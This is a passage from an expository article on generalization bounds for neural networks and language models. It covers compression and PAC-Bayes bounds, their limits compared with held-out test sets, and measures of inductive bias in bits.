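These bounds depend on how well a network suits its data, whereas the VC dimension does not. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10 the convolutional network compressed better and its bound was lower. When they scrambled the pixels of the images, it did worse than the fully connected one. When they shuffled the labels, the bound for both was 100%.

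### Guarantees for language models

Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and their usual loss has no upper limit, so the standard bounds do not apply directly. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) smoothed the model's predictions to give the loss an upper limit. They also used a new form of compression, and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, the largest of which had nearly a billion parameters. The larger models compressed better and had tighter bounds.

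The compression was so severe that the compressed models wrote poor text. The bounds also counted each document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on each other. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) used martingales, a mathematical tool for sequences of dependent events, to count every token instead. A training set has far more tokens than documents, so a model can keep a longer description and still have a useful bound. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes good text.

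*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studied models whose training data grow in proportion to their number of parameters. A bound that depends only on the ratio of parameters to tokens would be the same for every model size. The paper found that in larger models the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights harms performance less, so its bounds on the generalisation gap become tighter as the models grow.

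### What a non-vacuous bound leaves out

Most of these guarantees apply to a compressed or randomised version of the network, not to the original, and the compressed version may be much worse. Lotfi and colleagues' compressed ImageNet network took up 46.3 KB and had an error bound of about 94%. Catoni's formula, worked backwards, implies that it misclassified nearly three quarters of its own training images. The bound is this low mainly because the network, though a poor classifier, took few bits to describe.

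Zhang and Louis make this criticism of the method in general. In their tests, the compressed network's training error was large and rose with the amount of data until it was close to its test error, while the complexity term hardly changed. They conclude that the bound reflects how well the network was compressed more than why the original network generalises. Lotfi and colleagues point out that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better. After weighing positive and negative results, Ebtekar and colleagues consider it still unclear whether such explanations apply to practical networks.

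A held-out test set gives a much tighter bound on the true error. The network is fixed before testing, so the bound covers only one rule and needs no term for the size of the class or the length of the description. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error, but those images cannot be used for training.

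The same reasoning explains the low figures in the last column of the table. Lotfi and colleagues trained on one part of the data and calculated the bound on the rest. Nearly all the learning took place in the first part, so the bound amounted to a validation test. These figures include the 16.6% for CIFAR-10, which Wilson cites as evidence that such bounds work. Without the held-out data, the CIFAR-10 bound is 58.2%. Lotfi and colleagues regard weaker bounds like this one as more informative because they cover the whole learning process.

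A test result also doesn't show what would happen with another architecture or dataset. Gastpar and colleagues contrast test results with the VC bound, which gives predictions for a wide range of learners before any of them is trained. Because it is so general, the VC bound is vacuous for large networks.

### Measuring bias in bits

Another way to measure bias is by the information a learner needs in addition to its data. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) defines this as the negative logarithm of the share of hypotheses that generalise well among those that fit the training data. If one in 1,000 of the hypotheses that fit also generalises well, the learner's bias must supply about 10 bits.

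In the earlier example of functions on the numbers 0 to 18, the target is x and the learner knows its values at 4, 8 and 11. Among all functions, 19^16 fit these values, so the learner needs 68 more bits to identify the target. Among polynomials up to the third degree, 19 fit, and the learner needs 4.2 bits. Among linear functions, only the target fits, so the learner needs no more bits, and the restriction to linear functions has supplied all 68. The rival cubic class is as small as the linear class, but the only function in it that fits is wrong, so no further information could help. The measure in bits therefore depends on whether the class suits the task, unlike a count of rules or labellings.

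*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) draws hypotheses at random and uses the distribution of their losses to estimate how rare the good ones are, because nobody can list all the functions a neural network can represent. By this measure, tasks with more input dimensions need more inductive bias, and neural networks provide a lot of it compared with other flexible model classes. By VC dimension, however, large networks count as weakly biased. The two measures differ because the VC dimension takes into account every labelling a network can produce, however rarely, while random draws reflect which functions it tends to produce.

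The measure requires knowing which hypotheses generalise, so it cannot provide a guarantee before anyone has data from the task. Zhang and Louis studied a related quantity that needs only the training set, the probability that a network with random weights fits the labels. A PAC-Bayes bound based on this probability was close to the test error on two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. It ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty and rose with label noise, whereas a leading PAC-Bayes measure calculated from the trained weights gave almost the same value for all three. However, Zhang and Louis estimated the probability by replacing the network with a Gaussian process, so the bound does not depend on the optimiser or learning rate, and it misses any features that the network learns during training.
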